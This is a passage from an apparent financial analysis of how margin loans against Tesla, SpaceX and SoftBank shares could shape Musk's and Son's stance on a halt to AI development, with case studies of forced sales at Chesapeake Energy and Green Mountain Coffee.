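The latest figure comes from *Tesla's cap on Elon Musk's loans comes with loophole* (Wise, 2026), which reports that Musk had pledged 207,498,721 shares by September 30. However, Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, a supplement to its annual report filed in April 2026, describes exactly the same number of Musk's shares as "eligible to be pledged", while it describes the 1,376,373 shares of his brother Kimbal, a Tesla director, simply as "pledged". This difference is probably deliberate. The words that Wise quotes from the 2026 proxy statement fit either description,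 so 207 million is best treated as an upper limit. It is about half of the 413 million shares that Musk's trust held at the end of 2025.

### Pledged shares with little or no debt

Musk has reportedly said he has no personal loans against Tesla stock. That could be true even if he has pledged all 207 million shares, because they may secure only an undrawn credit line. If the shares are only eligible to be pledged, he may have obtained Tesla's approval to pledge them in case he wants to borrow later.

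Tesla gives some support to his statement. At the end of 2025, its directors and executive officers had together borrowed less than 1% of the value of their pledged shares. With Tesla's stock at about $450, 1% was roughly $940 million, so Musk owed less than that and may have owed nothing. At a trigger ratio of 40%, even a $940 million debt would have had a trigger price of only about $11.

But Tesla relied on the insiders' own written statements, and its figure is almost a year old. Musk could have borrowed much more since then. It's also unclear how broadly he meant "personal loans". He might not have included a loan to his trust, which Tesla's figure should include if the pledged shares secured it.

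### Tesla's $3.5 billion cap

Many large technology companies bar their executives from pledging shares. Wise names Apple, Nvidia and Microsoft as examples. Tesla says it allows pledging because insiders who can borrow don't have to sell, and that it limits the borrowing to reduce the risk of forced sales. Since 2023 it has capped the chief executive's borrowing at $3.5 billion or 25% of the value of the pledged shares, whichever is lower. Other directors and officers may borrow up to 15% of the value of their pledged shares.

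At $73 billion, Musk's pledged shares are worth about $352 each. A debt of $3.5 billion would be 4.8% of their value. For that to become 25%, their value would have to drop to $14 billion:

price at 25% = $3.5 billion / (207.5 million × 0.25) = $67

This is 81% below $352. Tesla's closing price fell about 74% between November 2021 and January 2023, its largest fall since it became a large company. The same fall from $352 would take the stock to about $93 and the ratio to 18%.

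The 25% limit is Tesla's own rule, and a lender's trigger ratio would probably be higher. At 40%, the trigger price would be $42, so Tesla's rule could force Musk to act before his bank did. Tesla gives the example of a director who borrows $240,000, the full 15% allowed, against 1,000 shares at $1,600 each. If the price falls to $1,200, the director has to repay $60,000 to get back within the limit. The policy works like a margin call from the company, though Tesla's board could waive it, while a bank's call is harder to escape.

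Musk could also satisfy both Tesla and the bank by pledging more shares. If he pledged all 413 million shares in his trust, a $3.5 billion debt would not reach 25% of their value until the share price fell to $34. He can't easily protect himself in other ways, because Tesla, like Oracle, forbids insiders from hedging with options or similar contracts.

Tesla checks on these loans less formally than Oracle does. An Oracle committee reviews Ellison's pledges every quarter, whereas Tesla's managers report to the board "if necessary". The managers review a proposed loan before approving it, then ask for updates on the debt and the number of pledged shares. Insiders must confirm at least once a year that they are complying, which is probably enough for a debt of 5% but not for one of 30%.

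### The exception for taxes

The cap does not apply to money that Musk borrows to pay the required tax withholding or the "Offset Amount" due under his 2018 and 2025 stock awards. For these loans he may pledge any Tesla shares he owns, including shares from the awards, and Tesla limits neither the debt nor the ratio. Wise adds that Musk may borrow beyond the cap for "other purposes", but Tesla's April text lists only these two payments.

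The 2018 award gives Musk options to buy 303,960,630 shares at $23.34 each. A Delaware judge struck the award down in 2024, but the state's supreme court restored it in December 2025, allowing him to exercise the options in 2026. If he exercised them all at a share price of $352, he would gain just under $100 billion. Federal income tax on that gain at 37% would be about $37 billion, more than ten times the cap.

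Musk could pay this tax by selling about 105 million shares, or 2.8% of the company. Tesla says the exception is meant to allow orderly share sales and avoid disrupting the market. A loan would spare other shareholders a large sale now, but could lead to a forced sale later.

The table compares the capped loan with a debt of $40.5 billion, which is the full $3.5 billion plus the estimated tax. The percentages in brackets show the fall from $352.

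| Debt | Pledged shares | Ratio at $352 | Trigger price at a 40% ratio | At a 50% ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion | 207 million | 5% | $42 (88%) | $34 (90%) |
| $40.5 billion | 413 million, all the shares in his trust | 28% | $245 (30%) | $196 (44%) |
| $40.5 billion | 717 million, including the option shares | 16% | $141 (60%) | $113 (68%) |

If Musk borrowed the money to pay all the tax, a fall in Tesla's stock as large as several in its past could lead to a margin call. It is uncertain how much the option shares would help. Under an agreement with Tesla, Musk would forfeit them if he failed to meet a service condition, so a lender that counted them at full value would be relying on him to stay at Tesla, and it might give them little value until he had met the condition.

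Musk would also owe interest, which at 6% would come to $2.4 billion a year on a $40.5 billion debt. Tesla has never paid a dividend, so he would have to find the cash elsewhere, sell shares, or let the debt grow.

The service condition may also delay the tax. If an owner could still forfeit shares, US law normally taxes them only when that risk ends, unless the owner elects to pay at the start. A halt that lowered Tesla's share price before then would also lower Musk's tax. But if the halt came after he had borrowed to pay the tax, he would still owe the whole debt while his collateral lost value. A halt could therefore be much riskier for him after such a loan than before it.

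Musk might not borrow at all. In late 2021, when an earlier set of options was about to expire, he sold about $16 billion of Tesla stock and used much of the money for tax. He could have borrowed instead, since Tesla then allowed him loans of up to 25% of the value of his pledged shares, which were worth around $100 billion. The exception permits Musk to take a dangerous loan, but his past behavior suggests he would sell at least some shares first.

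### The margin loan for Twitter

Musk came closest to a very large loan against his Tesla shares in 2022, when he was buying Twitter for about $44 billion. His first financing plan, filed that April, included $13 billion in bank loans against Twitter itself, $21 billion in equity from Musk, and a $12.5 billion margin loan to Musk. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley would make the margin loan against $62.5 billion of Tesla shares, so the loan-to-value ratio would start at 20%. A margin call would follow if the ratio reached 35%, which would take a 43% fall in Tesla's share price.

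Tesla closed at $998 on April 25, the day Twitter accepted the offer. The next day it fell 12%, losing about $126 billion in market value, nearly three times the price of Twitter. The whole stock market also fell that day, but by much less, and investors had reason to worry that Musk would sell shares. He sold about $8.5 billion worth that week, then said he planned no more sales.

On May 5 Musk cut the margin loan to $6.25 billion, after investors including Larry Ellison promised $7.1 billion towards the purchase. On May 25 he dropped the rest of the loan and raised his own equity commitment to $33.5 billion. His filings did not explain why. The new investors and the cash from his share sales reduced how much he needed to borrow, and the fall in Tesla's share price had made the original loan nearly impossible.

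At a share price of $998, the full loan would have required 63 million Tesla shares. Musk owned about 173 million and, at the last count, had already pledged 88 million of them, which left about 84 million. By May 24 the price had fallen to $628, so the same loan would have required 100 million shares, but after his April sales he had only about 75 million unpledged. The smaller loan would have required 50 million shares, two-thirds of his unpledged shares.

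Tesla's shares rose 7% on May 26, the first trading day after Musk announced that he was dropping the loan. The Nasdaq rose almost 3% that day, so the news explains at most part of the gain. Investors may have been glad that no bank would hold another large block of Tesla stock. They also may not have thought much about where his extra equity would come from, since the most likely source was more sales of Tesla shares.

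Musk was right to drop the loan. The purchase closed on October 27, 2022, with Tesla at $225 after its three-for-one split. A loan made that day at 20% of the pledged shares' value would have had a trigger price of $129, and Tesla closed below that eight weeks later, on December 22. On January 3 it closed at $108, which would have raised the loan to about 42% of the shares' value. To bring even the smaller loan back to 20%, Musk would have had to pledge 289 million shares in total. He had no more than about 200 million available, and fewer after he sold shares in November and December.

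Musk avoided a forced sale by selling early. He sold about $23 billion of Tesla stock during 2022, including $6.9 billion in August, when he was trying to get out of buying Twitter. He said it was "important to avoid an emergency sale of Tesla stock" in case Twitter made him complete the purchase and some investors withdrew. In December he publicly advised people against margin debt in a volatile market. This is good evidence that he dislikes the risk of a forced sale, and it shows he was willing to sell a great deal of stock, and annoy Tesla's other shareholders, to avoid it.

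### When Musk has pushed the price down himself

On May 1, 2020, Musk wrote on Twitter that Tesla's stock price was too high in his opinion. The shares fell 10% that day, to $701, which cost Tesla about $14 billion in market value and Musk about $3 billion. He presumably would not have written this if he feared a falling share price above all else.

The remark barely affected his loans, however. He had pledged about 18.5 million shares, then worth $12.9 billion. If he still owed the $507 million he had owed a year earlier, his loan-to-value ratio rose from 3.5% to 3.9%. Tesla's share price would have had to fall to $110 for the ratio to reach 25%. Musk was willing to lose $3 billion on paper, but he had no reason to fear a forced sale.

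A poll Musk held in November 2021 caused a larger fall. He asked his Twitter followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla stock, and promised to do what they chose. They voted yes, and the shares fell 16% over the next two trading days. The value of his pledged shares fell by about $17 billion, to around $90 billion. If he had borrowed the full 25% that Tesla then allowed, his loan-to-value ratio would have risen to 30%, which is uncomfortable but still below the 35% trigger that banks offered him the next spring. He had already arranged some of the sales in September, so the poll was partly a way to announce sales he had to make anyway because his options were expiring.

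In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk was among the best-known signatories. Tesla's shares rose slightly on March 29, when the news spread. Musk had pledged 238 million shares, worth about $46 billion, and a debt at the new $3.5 billion cap would have been less than 8% of that. Tesla's share price would have had to fall about 70%, to $59, for that debt to reach 25% of the pledged shares' value.

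Musk also had little to lose from the six-month pause. Tesla dates his role as chief executive of xAI to March 2023, the same month as the letter, and xAI had no model yet. The pause would have held back OpenAI while xAI hired staff and bought computers. Musk may have signed sincerely, since he had warned about AI for years. But his support for a pause that would mostly have bound a competitor is weak evidence that he would stop his own company's most expensive project.

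None of these episodes involved a leader who was close to a margin call, but they do weaken the broader claim that Musk avoids anything that might lower the price of his shares. If he opposed a halt today while owing $3.5 billion or less, his loans would be a poor explanation and his 2025 pay award a better one. The award could give him another 424 million Tesla shares, but only if Tesla reaches a series of targets, including market values that rise from $2 trillion at the lowest step to $8.5 trillion at the highest. A halt that kept Tesla below those values could cost him far more than any forced sale.

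Statements that move share prices can also leave the speaker owing damages to investors. In March 2026 a federal jury found that two statements Musk made in May 2022, while he was trying to buy Twitter, had violated securities law by misleading investors who then sold Twitter shares. Tesla notes that he can still appeal. An honest announcement of a halt would not carry the same liability, but a vague or premature one might, and paying damages would leave Musk with less cash to offer a lender.

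### What a halt at xAI would do to Musk's collateral

Musk has far more freedom to halt xAI than Ellison has to halt anything at OpenAI. SpaceX is offering Class A shares to the public, according to its *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026), while Musk's control comes from a second class of stock with more votes per share. He has 85.1% of the votes, so he could replace directors who opposed a halt. Minority shareholders could sue but could not outvote him.

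He would also bear more of the cost than anyone else. He owned about 5.1 billion SpaceX shares when the company published its filing in May 2026, along with roughly 350 million options at $8.39 each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Trillionaire Milestone Is Step Closer With SpaceX Filing* (2026). Each $10 drop in the share price would cost him about $51 billion on the shares alone.

How far SpaceX's share price would fall depends on who else halted. Axios reported that SpaceX lost $4.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $18.67 billion, and another $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Training AI systems is expensive, so a halt at xAI would save money, and SpaceX could rent the idle computers to other developers. It already has a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which is about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. A halt that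 included Anthropic would put much of this income at risk, so a coordinated halt might hurt SpaceX more than stopping alone. But stopping alone would let competitors overtake xAI, and investors who had bought SpaceX for its AI business would probably sell their shares.

A halt would probably hurt SpaceX's shares most, so any loan secured by them would be more exposed to a halt than Musk's Tesla loans are. The known limits on his borrowing, however, apply to his Tesla shares. In October 2022, the month he bought Twitter, Musk borrowed $1 billion from SpaceX against some of his stock in the company, and he repaid it in November. US law forbids listed companies to make such personal loans to their executives, so he would now have to borrow from a bank.

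Ellison has reportedly pledged some SpaceX shares, as Ehsan describes, so banks evidently accept them as collateral. If Musk pledged his own, SpaceX would have to disclose how many in its prospectus and later proxy statements. He could lose more votes per share in a forced sale than he would at Tesla, because shares with extra votes usually convert to ordinary shares when they are sold. But he has enough votes that he could lose quite a few and still keep control.

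Tesla's direct links with xAI are small. Tesla invested about $2 billion in xAI, roughly 0.15% of Tesla's market value, and that investment became a stake in SpaceX. In 2025 Tesla also sold xAI about $430 million of goods and services, mainly large batteries. Losing both the investment and the sales would barely affect Tesla's finances.

The greater danger to Tesla's share price is that investors value the company for its own AI products. Tesla's *Building a World of Amazing Abundance* (2026), released before the annual meeting on December 3, 2026, promotes its self-driving taxis in seven US cities, its humanoid robots and its work on "real-world super intelligence". A halt limited to xAI's language models would not apply to these. If Musk said that AI in general had become too dangerous to develop further, investors might reasonably wonder how long Tesla's programs would last.

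If the announcement halved Tesla's price to $176, Musk's ratio with $3.5 billion of debt would be just under 10%, far too low for a margin call. If the bank demanded full repayment anyway, he could repay it by selling 20 million shares, about 5% of those in his trust, plus some more to cover tax. His paper loss on the trust's shares would be $73 billion. If he had instead borrowed $40.5 billion against only the trust's shares, the ratio after the same fall would be 56%, and he would need more collateral or cash within days. He might have to pledge his option shares, if the bank would take them, or borrow against his SpaceX stake, which would also be losing value.

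A merger between Tesla and SpaceX could tie Musk's pledged shares much more closely to xAI. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) reported that each company's board formed a special committee in October 2026 to explore one. Whichever company's stock replaced the other's, the shares securing Musk's loans would then be shares in a company that owned xAI. A halt would directly reduce the value of his collateral, though the rocket, satellite and car businesses would limit the fall.

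The merger might also bring forward the payments for which Musk may exceed the cap. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger*, reports that some of Musk's awards would pay out quickly in a merger. The 2025 award works somewhat like an option. Musk owes an Offset Amount of about $334 for each share he earns, so a tenth of the award would require about $14 billion before tax. He could cover that by giving up some of the shares. If he borrowed the money instead, he would enter the merger with several times the debt that the cap normally allows, just as his collateral became more sensitive to a halt.

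## Masayoshi Son's loans against SoftBank shares

Masayoshi Son founded SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, and owns just over a third of it. By December 2025 he had pledged about 31% of his shares to banks. SoftBank has also borrowed tens of billions of dollars against its investments, mainly OpenAI and Arm, the British chip designer it controls. A fall in AI valuations could therefore lead both Son's and SoftBank's lenders to ask for more collateral at about the same time. Unlike Musk, Son cannot order a halt at OpenAI, the AI developer he depends on most.

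### How many shares Son has pledged

Japan requires anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company to report the stake and any important contracts over the shares. Son's reports name his lenders, whereas US proxy statements do not have to. In June 2019 he had 19 lenders, including Credit Suisse and Julius Baer, according to Fortune (2019). He had pledged 38% of his stake by then, triple the level of June 2013.

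The percentage pledged has since fallen. Bloomberg News' *Son Now Has 35% of His SoftBank Shares Pledged as Collateral* put the pledged total at 175.25 million shares in February 2023. The Straits Times' *SoftBank's CEO trims share pledges by $2.7b after AI rally* (2025) reported that Son had recently withdrawn 19.4 million shares, worth $2.1 billion, which left about 154.2 million pledged. After SoftBank's four-for-one split in January 2026, that equals 617 million shares.

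On August 7, 2026, SoftBank's market value was ¥30.9 trillion, according to the Chinese news report *利空突袭，万亿巨头直线跳水，日本股市下挫* (凤凰网, 2026). That is roughly ¥5,400, or $34, a share. If Son had pledged no more shares since December, his pledged shares were worth about $21 billion and his unpledged shares about $45 billion.

Son does not disclose how much he owes the banks or his trigger ratios, but the 2023 figures suggest a limit on his debt at the time. SoftBank's share price was about ¥5,700 (¥1,425 adjusted for the split), so his pledged shares were worth $7.5 billion. If his trigger ratio was 50%, he could have owed at most about $3.7 billion without a margin call. He may have borrowed more since, but he has also taken collateral back, which banks rarely allow when a loan is close to its trigger.

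The table shows how far SoftBank's share price would have to fall from its August level to cause a margin call.

| Debt to banks | Fall needed at a 40% trigger ratio | At a 50% ratio | At a 50% ratio, with all available shares pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 64% | 71% | 91% |
| $5 billion | 40% | 52% | 85% |
| $8 billion | 4% | 23% | 76% |

As with Ellison, a margin call on one of several loans could come sooner than these totals suggest.

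### What Son owes SoftBank

Son also owes SoftBank about $3.9 billion. In 2021 he took a 17.25% interest in two of its funds, Vision Fund 2 and a Latin America fund, without paying for it up front. SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) gives the balances at the end of March 2026 as $3.13 billion for Vision Fund 2 and $734 million for the Latin America fund. A charge of 3% a year on the unpaid purchase price is added to both.

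These debts are much safer for Son than a bank loan. He can repay them at any time until the end of each fund's life, which Fortune (2022) gives as 12 years, with a possible two-year extension. A fall in SoftBank's share price does not bring that date forward. SoftBank holds his fund interests and a personal guarantee as security, and he has also deposited 44.3 million SoftBank shares, worth about $1.5 billion in August. The funds can take those shares only if Son still owes them money after they have claimed on the other security.

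The debts reduce what Son could offer a bank, since he can't pledge the deposited shares and a careful lender would take the $3.9 billion into account. He may also owe money for SB Northstar, a SoftBank subsidiary that traded listed shares. He owns a third of it and has guaranteed to cover his share of whatever it can't repay SoftBank when it is wound up. Envalith, a site that summarizes company filings, puts the subsidiary's cumulative loss at ¥720.9 billion. A third of that is about $1.5 billion, before subtracting anything Son has already paid in.

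Vision Fund 2 also gives Son a direct interest in OpenAI, because it holds SoftBank's OpenAI shares. He receives nothing from the fund until its investments are worth more than 130% of what they cost, and he gets his full share only at 200%. Any payout goes first towards his debt. At the end of March 2026 SoftBank recorded no value for his interest, even after large gains on OpenAI. If OpenAI's value kept rising, his payouts might eventually clear the debt. A long halt would make that less likely but would not lead to a margin call on this debt.

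### SoftBank's loans against Arm and OpenAI

SoftBank's own loans are probably much larger than Son's. Between March 2025 and March 2026, it increased its margin loan against Arm shares from $8.5 billion to $20 billion. In August 2026, it took out a two-year, $10 billion loan against its OpenAI shares from a group led by Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Mizuho, Apollo and Sumitomo Mitsui. Earlier talks had stalled because OpenAI is a private company and hard to value, according to The Star's *SoftBank books lower Q1 profit, gain on Intel stake* (2026).

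The table lists the main loans that SoftBank might have to repay early if its investments lost value. The OpenAI figure is from August 2026 and the others are from the end of March.

| Amount | Collateral | If the collateral is worth less than the debt |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 769 million Arm shares | SoftBank does not owe the rest |
| $10 billion | OpenAI shares | SoftBank has guaranteed the loan |
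| $7.5 billion | 13.4 billion shares in SoftBank Corp., its Japanese mobile phone company | SoftBank does not owe the rest |
| $5.1 billion | Vision Fund 2's interests in its subsidiaries | SoftBank's liability is limited |

In each case, the borrower may have to add cash or repay early if there is a "significant decrease" in the value of the collateral. SoftBank does not publish the trigger ratios. If the trigger ratio on the Arm loan were 50%, the trigger price would be $20 billion / (769 million × 0.50), or $52 a share, which is about Arm's 2023 IPO price. At a ratio of 40%, the trigger price would be $65.

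The trigger for the OpenAI loan is harder to estimate. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, SoftBank's eventual 13% stake would be worth about $111 billion, or 11 times the loan, but SoftBank may have pledged only part of it. OpenAI also has no daily share price, so the lenders have to rely on a new funding round or an appraisal. Their margin call might come weeks after a halt, while Son's lenders would see SoftBank's shares fall within minutes.

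SoftBank has also borrowed heavily without collateral. In March 2026 it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan to cover it until it found longer-term funding. *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SoftBank drew $30 billion of the loan and planned to repay the last $25.9 billion on September 15. By then it had signed an $11.87 billion two-year loan with about 20 banks. It also sold a record $11 billion of junk bonds that month, at the highest yields it has ever paid, according to AsiaOne's *SoftBank junk bond sale raises stakes for CEO Son's all-in AI bet* (2026). These deals gave SoftBank more time to repay, but at a higher cost.

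In normal times, SoftBank tries to keep its net debt below 25% of the value of its investments. But its measure leaves out margin loans backed by the shares of companies it has invested in. The credit rating agency S&P includes them and put the figure at 33% at the end of March, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SoftBank's AI Funding Plans to Face Reckoning at Earnings*. S&P's figure is more useful for judging the effects of a halt, because SoftBank would probably use its own cash to avoid losing its Arm shares, even though it doesn't have to.

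### How a fall in AI valuations could strain Son and SoftBank together

Because SoftBank has debt, a fall in the value of its investments causes a larger percentage fall in the value left for its shareholders. Suppose the investments are worth $100 and the debt is $33, a ratio close to S&P's estimate, which leaves shareholders with $67. If a halt cut the value of the investments by 40%, to $60, the debt would still be $33 and shareholders would have $27, a loss of about 60%.

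SoftBank's share price might fall by more or less than 60%. Its market value of ¥30.9 trillion in August was already 47% below the ¥58.3 trillion that The Star gives for its net assets. In a crisis, investors might want a larger discount, or they might decide the price already allowed for some bad news. If the shares fell 60%, from ¥5,400 to ¥2,160, a $3.7 billion loan to Son would rise from 18% of the value of his pledged shares to about 45%. A $5 billion loan would rise from 24% to 60%, and he would probably face a margin call.

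SoftBank would need cash at the same time. Its debt would have risen from 33% to 55% of the value of its investments, and the OpenAI lenders could call on its guarantee. It could draw on the cash it keeps to cover two years of bond repayments, borrow more at even higher rates, or sell investments while their prices were low. Large sales of Arm shares would reduce the value of the collateral for the Arm loan. They would probably also lower SoftBank's share price, which would reduce the value of Son's collateral further.

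Son would have to meet his own margin calls with little help from SoftBank, which paid him and his companies only $134 million in dividends in the year to March 2026. SoftBank could support its share price by buying back shares, but that would use cash its lenders might be demanding. Son's best protection is his unpledged SoftBank shares. They would lose value when he needed them, but the table above suggests they would be enough unless he owed much more than he seems to have owed in 2023.

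A milder shock is unlikely to start this process. SoftBank's shares fell as much as 13% in a day in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. A fall of that size would have raised a loan from 25% of its collateral's value to only 29%.

### The March 2020 repurchases

SoftBank's share price fell by more than half between mid-February and March 19, 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread and investors worried about its debts. The company then announced very large share repurchases. These raised the value of Son's pledged shares, so they could look like a founder using company money to avoid a margin call.

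But by early February, before the crash, another investor was already asking SoftBank to repurchase up to $20 billion of its shares. Elliott Management, a US hedge fund that buys stakes in companies and presses them to change, had built a stake of more than $2.5 billion in SoftBank. On March 13 SoftBank announced repurchases of up to ¥500 billion, or less than $5 billion. The shares continued to fall, and S&P lowered its outlook for SoftBank's credit rating.

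On March 23 SoftBank announced a much larger plan to raise up to ¥4.5 trillion ($41 billion) from its investments. Up to ¥2 trillion would go to repurchases, and the rest to reducing debt and building up cash. Together the two repurchase plans came to about $23 billion, slightly more than Elliott had wanted. The shares rose almost 19% that day and about the same amount the next day. The Nikkei 225, an index of large Japanese companies, rose 2% and 7% on those days, so the wider market explains only a small part of the gain.

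Son's personal benefit was large. The Buenos Aires Times article *SoftBank's Son bets on himself with US$7.4-billion pledge* (2020) reported on March 24 that he had pledged 38.6% of his stake, worth $7.4 billion. The same shares had been worth about $5.2 billion at the March 19 closing price, so his lenders' collateral had gained more than $2 billion in two trading days.

Son's filing that day showed that he had pledged only 600,000 more shares, worth about $15 million at the low. If several banks had made margin calls and he had met them by pledging shares, the increase should have been far larger. His reported stake in SoftBank also rose, from 25.5% to 26.9%, so he does not seem to have been selling shares to repay the banks. However, he could have met a call with cash, or a lender could have waived it. The filing may describe his position some days earlier, before the shares reached their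 low.

The public evidence does not show that Son's pledges influenced the decision. He had a strong personal reason to want a higher share price, and in Taiwan, companies whose owners have pledged shares tend to buy back more stock. But Elliott's request, the crash and worries about SoftBank's credit are enough to explain the plan without the pledges. Records of a margin call that week, or of directors discussing Son's loans, would make the case for the pledges' influence much stronger.

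SoftBank would find it harder to do the same in an AI crash. In 2020 it could raise money from large stakes in Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, and in its own mobile phone business, neither of which depended on AI. It has since parted with its Alibaba shares. Between June and December 2025 it also sold its entire Nvidia stake for $5.83 billion and T-Mobile shares for $12.73 billion to help pay for its investment in OpenAI, according to The Next Web.

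### SoftBank's influence over a halt at OpenAI

SoftBank's influence over OpenAI was greatest before it paid for its shares. Under their March 2025 agreement, part of the money depended on conditions, chiefly that OpenAI reorganize into a more conventional company. In October 2025 the two companies changed the agreement so that SoftBank could invest the full amount whether or not OpenAI met those conditions. OpenAI completed the reorganization that month, and SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion in December. SoftBank then agreed to invest another $30 billion in three equal installments, the last due on October 1, 2026, which would bring its total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion.

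SoftBank could threaten to stay out of OpenAI's next funding round or to slow its part of Stargate, their joint project to build data centers, but it can't easily threaten to withhold money it has already paid. Either threat might matter to OpenAI, which still needs outside money, but would matter less if other investors were willing to replace SoftBank. SoftBank's borrowing costs also make it a less reliable source of new money than it was in 2025.

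SoftBank's 13% stake does not give it control of OpenAI. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. In October 2025 OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety questions. Son could tell the directors that halting development for safety reasons would ruin SoftBank, but they would be supposed to disregard that.

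If Son came to favor a halt, he could offer OpenAI new money on the condition that it stopped training larger models, but he could not force it to accept. He seems unlikely to try. SoftBank describes its mission as achieving "artificial super intelligence", and Son has said that the AI revolution will be 50 times the size of the internet bubble. He would probably oppose a halt even if he had no debts. His loans and SoftBank's give him another reason, and they could make him press OpenAI to restart training before the lenders had finished revaluing its shares.

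## Forced sales at Chesapeake Energy in 2008 and Green Mountain Coffee in 2012

There is no public sign that Ellison, Musk or Son has ever made a forced sale, but two earlier founders have. Aubrey McClendon, who co-founded the natural gas producer Chesapeake Energy, had to sell 94% of his shares in October 2008. Robert Stiller, the founder of Green Mountain Coffee Roasters, had to sell 37% of his in May 2012, and the board removed him as chairman the next day. Other bad news caused most of the fall in both companies' share prices, but the forced sales left the founders with fewer votes, and with fewer shares when prices rose again.

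### How McClendon lost his Chesapeake shares

McClendon borrowed to buy more of his own company's stock. He bought more than 11 million shares for about $319 million between September 2002 and April 2008. CBS News reported that he then bought another 2.45 million that spring for $108.4 million, or about $44 each. According to Hart Energy, a trade publication, he later said he had often bought on margin to show his confidence in the company.

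Chesapeake's shares reached a record $74 on July 2, 2008, a day before natural gas prices peaked. As gas prices fell and the financial crisis spread, the stock dropped to $35.86 by September 30. On October 10 it traded as low as $12 and closed at $16.52, according to McIntyre's report that day, *Margin Calls Wipe Out Chesapeake CEO Holdings (CHK)* (2008).

McClendon sold nearly all his shares between October 7 and 10, after three margin calls in a row. *In re Chesapeake Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a case summary by Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, a law firm that represented shareholders, puts the sale at 31.5 million shares, nearly 6% of the company, for more than $640 million, or about $20 a share. The same shares had been worth $2.3 billion at the July peak.

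His debt may not have looked reckless in July. If the lenders took the whole $640 million and that cleared the loans, his debt was about 26% of the value of his 33.4 million shares at the record price. By September 30 the ratio would have been 53%, and at $19 a share his entire holding would only just have covered the debt, so the lenders had little reason to wait. A comparable fall in Oracle's price leaves Ellison much further from a forced sale, because his debt is probably a far smaller part of his whole stake.

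### The $75 million award and the lawsuits

On December 31, 2008, less than three months after the forced sale, Chesapeake gave McClendon a new five-year contract and a $75 million award. The company let him invest in its wells alongside it, and Chesapeake Energy's *Definitive Proxy Statement* for 2009 reports that he could use the award, $43.5 million after tax, only to pay his share of the wells' costs. He would have to repay part of the award if he resigned within five years or if the company dismissed him for cause. The contract also capped his salary and bonuses.

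The board said the award recognized four deals that had brought in $10.3 billion in cash and drilling credits. When the SEC asked whether the forced sale had also played a part, Chesapeake Energy (2009) acknowledged that it "was a factor" in seeking the five-year commitment and tying the award to it. The directors had worried about McClendon's focus and motivation after he lost his stock, and some large shareholders had raised the same concern. The board also didn't want to give him a large block of new shares at a price it considered depressed.

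Other shareholders therefore paid to replace some of the incentive that McClendon had lost with his shares. The $43.5 million award was only about 7% of the $640 million forced sale, but it was an extraordinary payment when the stock had fallen by more than 75% since July. A column reposted by The Shareholder Forum (2009) asked whether good managers don't pursue such deals even without a bonus.

Several pension funds sued the directors, alleging that the pay committee had proposed the award after one day's consideration and without consulting any pay experts. The funds also objected to Chesapeake's $12.1 million purchase of McClendon's antique map collection that December. They asked the court to cancel the contract and to make Chesapeake forbid its senior officers from using its shares as collateral for margin loans. In a separate federal suit, a shareholder claimed that the board had used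 the bonus to bail McClendon out (Bolado, 2011, *Chesapeake Execs Sued Over $75M CEO Bonus*).

The pension funds recovered little. In August 2009 a judge refused to let one of them examine the company's books, the Associated Press (2009) reported. The court later dismissed the main case, the funds appealed, and the parties settled. McClendon agreed to buy back the maps but kept the $75 million, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chesapeake Settles Shareholder Lawsuit Over Executive Pay* (2011). Chesapeake also agreed to some governance changes, and the judge approved the settlement in January 2012, according to Pomerantz LLP's *Chesapeake Energy*.

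### How Stiller lost his chairmanship

Green Mountain sold coffee and Keurig single-cup machines. Stiller was its chairman but no longer its chief executive, and he had borrowed against his shares to pay for other investments. One was the donut maker Krispy Kreme, according to VTDigger (2013), a Vermont news site. Vermont Business Magazine's *San Diego law firm files class action suit against Green Mountain Coffee* (2012) cites a Bloomberg report linking the loan to Heritage Aviation, whose main investor was Stiller.

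Green Mountain's board had already tried to limit this borrowing in December 2011, when it banned new pledges from the start of 2012. But it let Stiller and William Davis, the lead director, keep their existing pledges.

On May 2, 2012, Green Mountain released disappointing quarterly results, and its stock lost almost half its value within a day. Deutsche Bank made a margin call on Bob Stiller, the company's founder. On May 7 his brokerage firm sold 5 million of his shares for $125.5 million, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Green Mountain Coffee Roasters removes founder Bob Stiller as chairman*. Green Mountain did not allow insiders to trade at the time, so the forced sale broke its policy.

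The board acted the next day. Green Mountain Coffee Roasters (2012) announced that Stiller would remain a director but lose the chairmanship, his committee seats and his pay. Davis lost his post as lead director after a forced sale of about 548,000 shares. He had also pledged about 204,000 more shares after the ban took effect. The board ordered both men to settle their margin loans by the end of the year.

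Stiller's punishment was somewhat harsh, because he had not chosen when to sell and the board had knowingly let him keep the loans. But he had also left himself very little spare collateral. Before the sale he owned about 13.4 million shares and had pledged 11.5 million of them. The other 1.9 million were worth only about $45 million at the May 7 closing price, probably far too little to top up his collateral, which usually takes more shares than a sale does. He also sold a $50 million stake in Krispy Kreme. In an interview carried by The Christian Science Monitor's *How Green Mountain stock plunge triggered chairman's ouster*, he told the Associated Press that the speed of the fall had surprised him.

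The board's order also put at risk the about 6.5 million shares that Stiller still had pledged after the sale. If he had needed to give up all of them to settle his loans, he would have kept only 14% of his original holding.

### How much the forced sales moved the price

At Green Mountain, the results came out several days before Stiller's forced sale, so their effects can be separated. The stock had already fallen by almost half, from roughly $50. Stiller's shares sold for about $25.10 each, and the stock closed that day at $24.30. The next day it rose 8.6% to $26.38, even though Vermont Business Magazine had reported the sale before the market opened.

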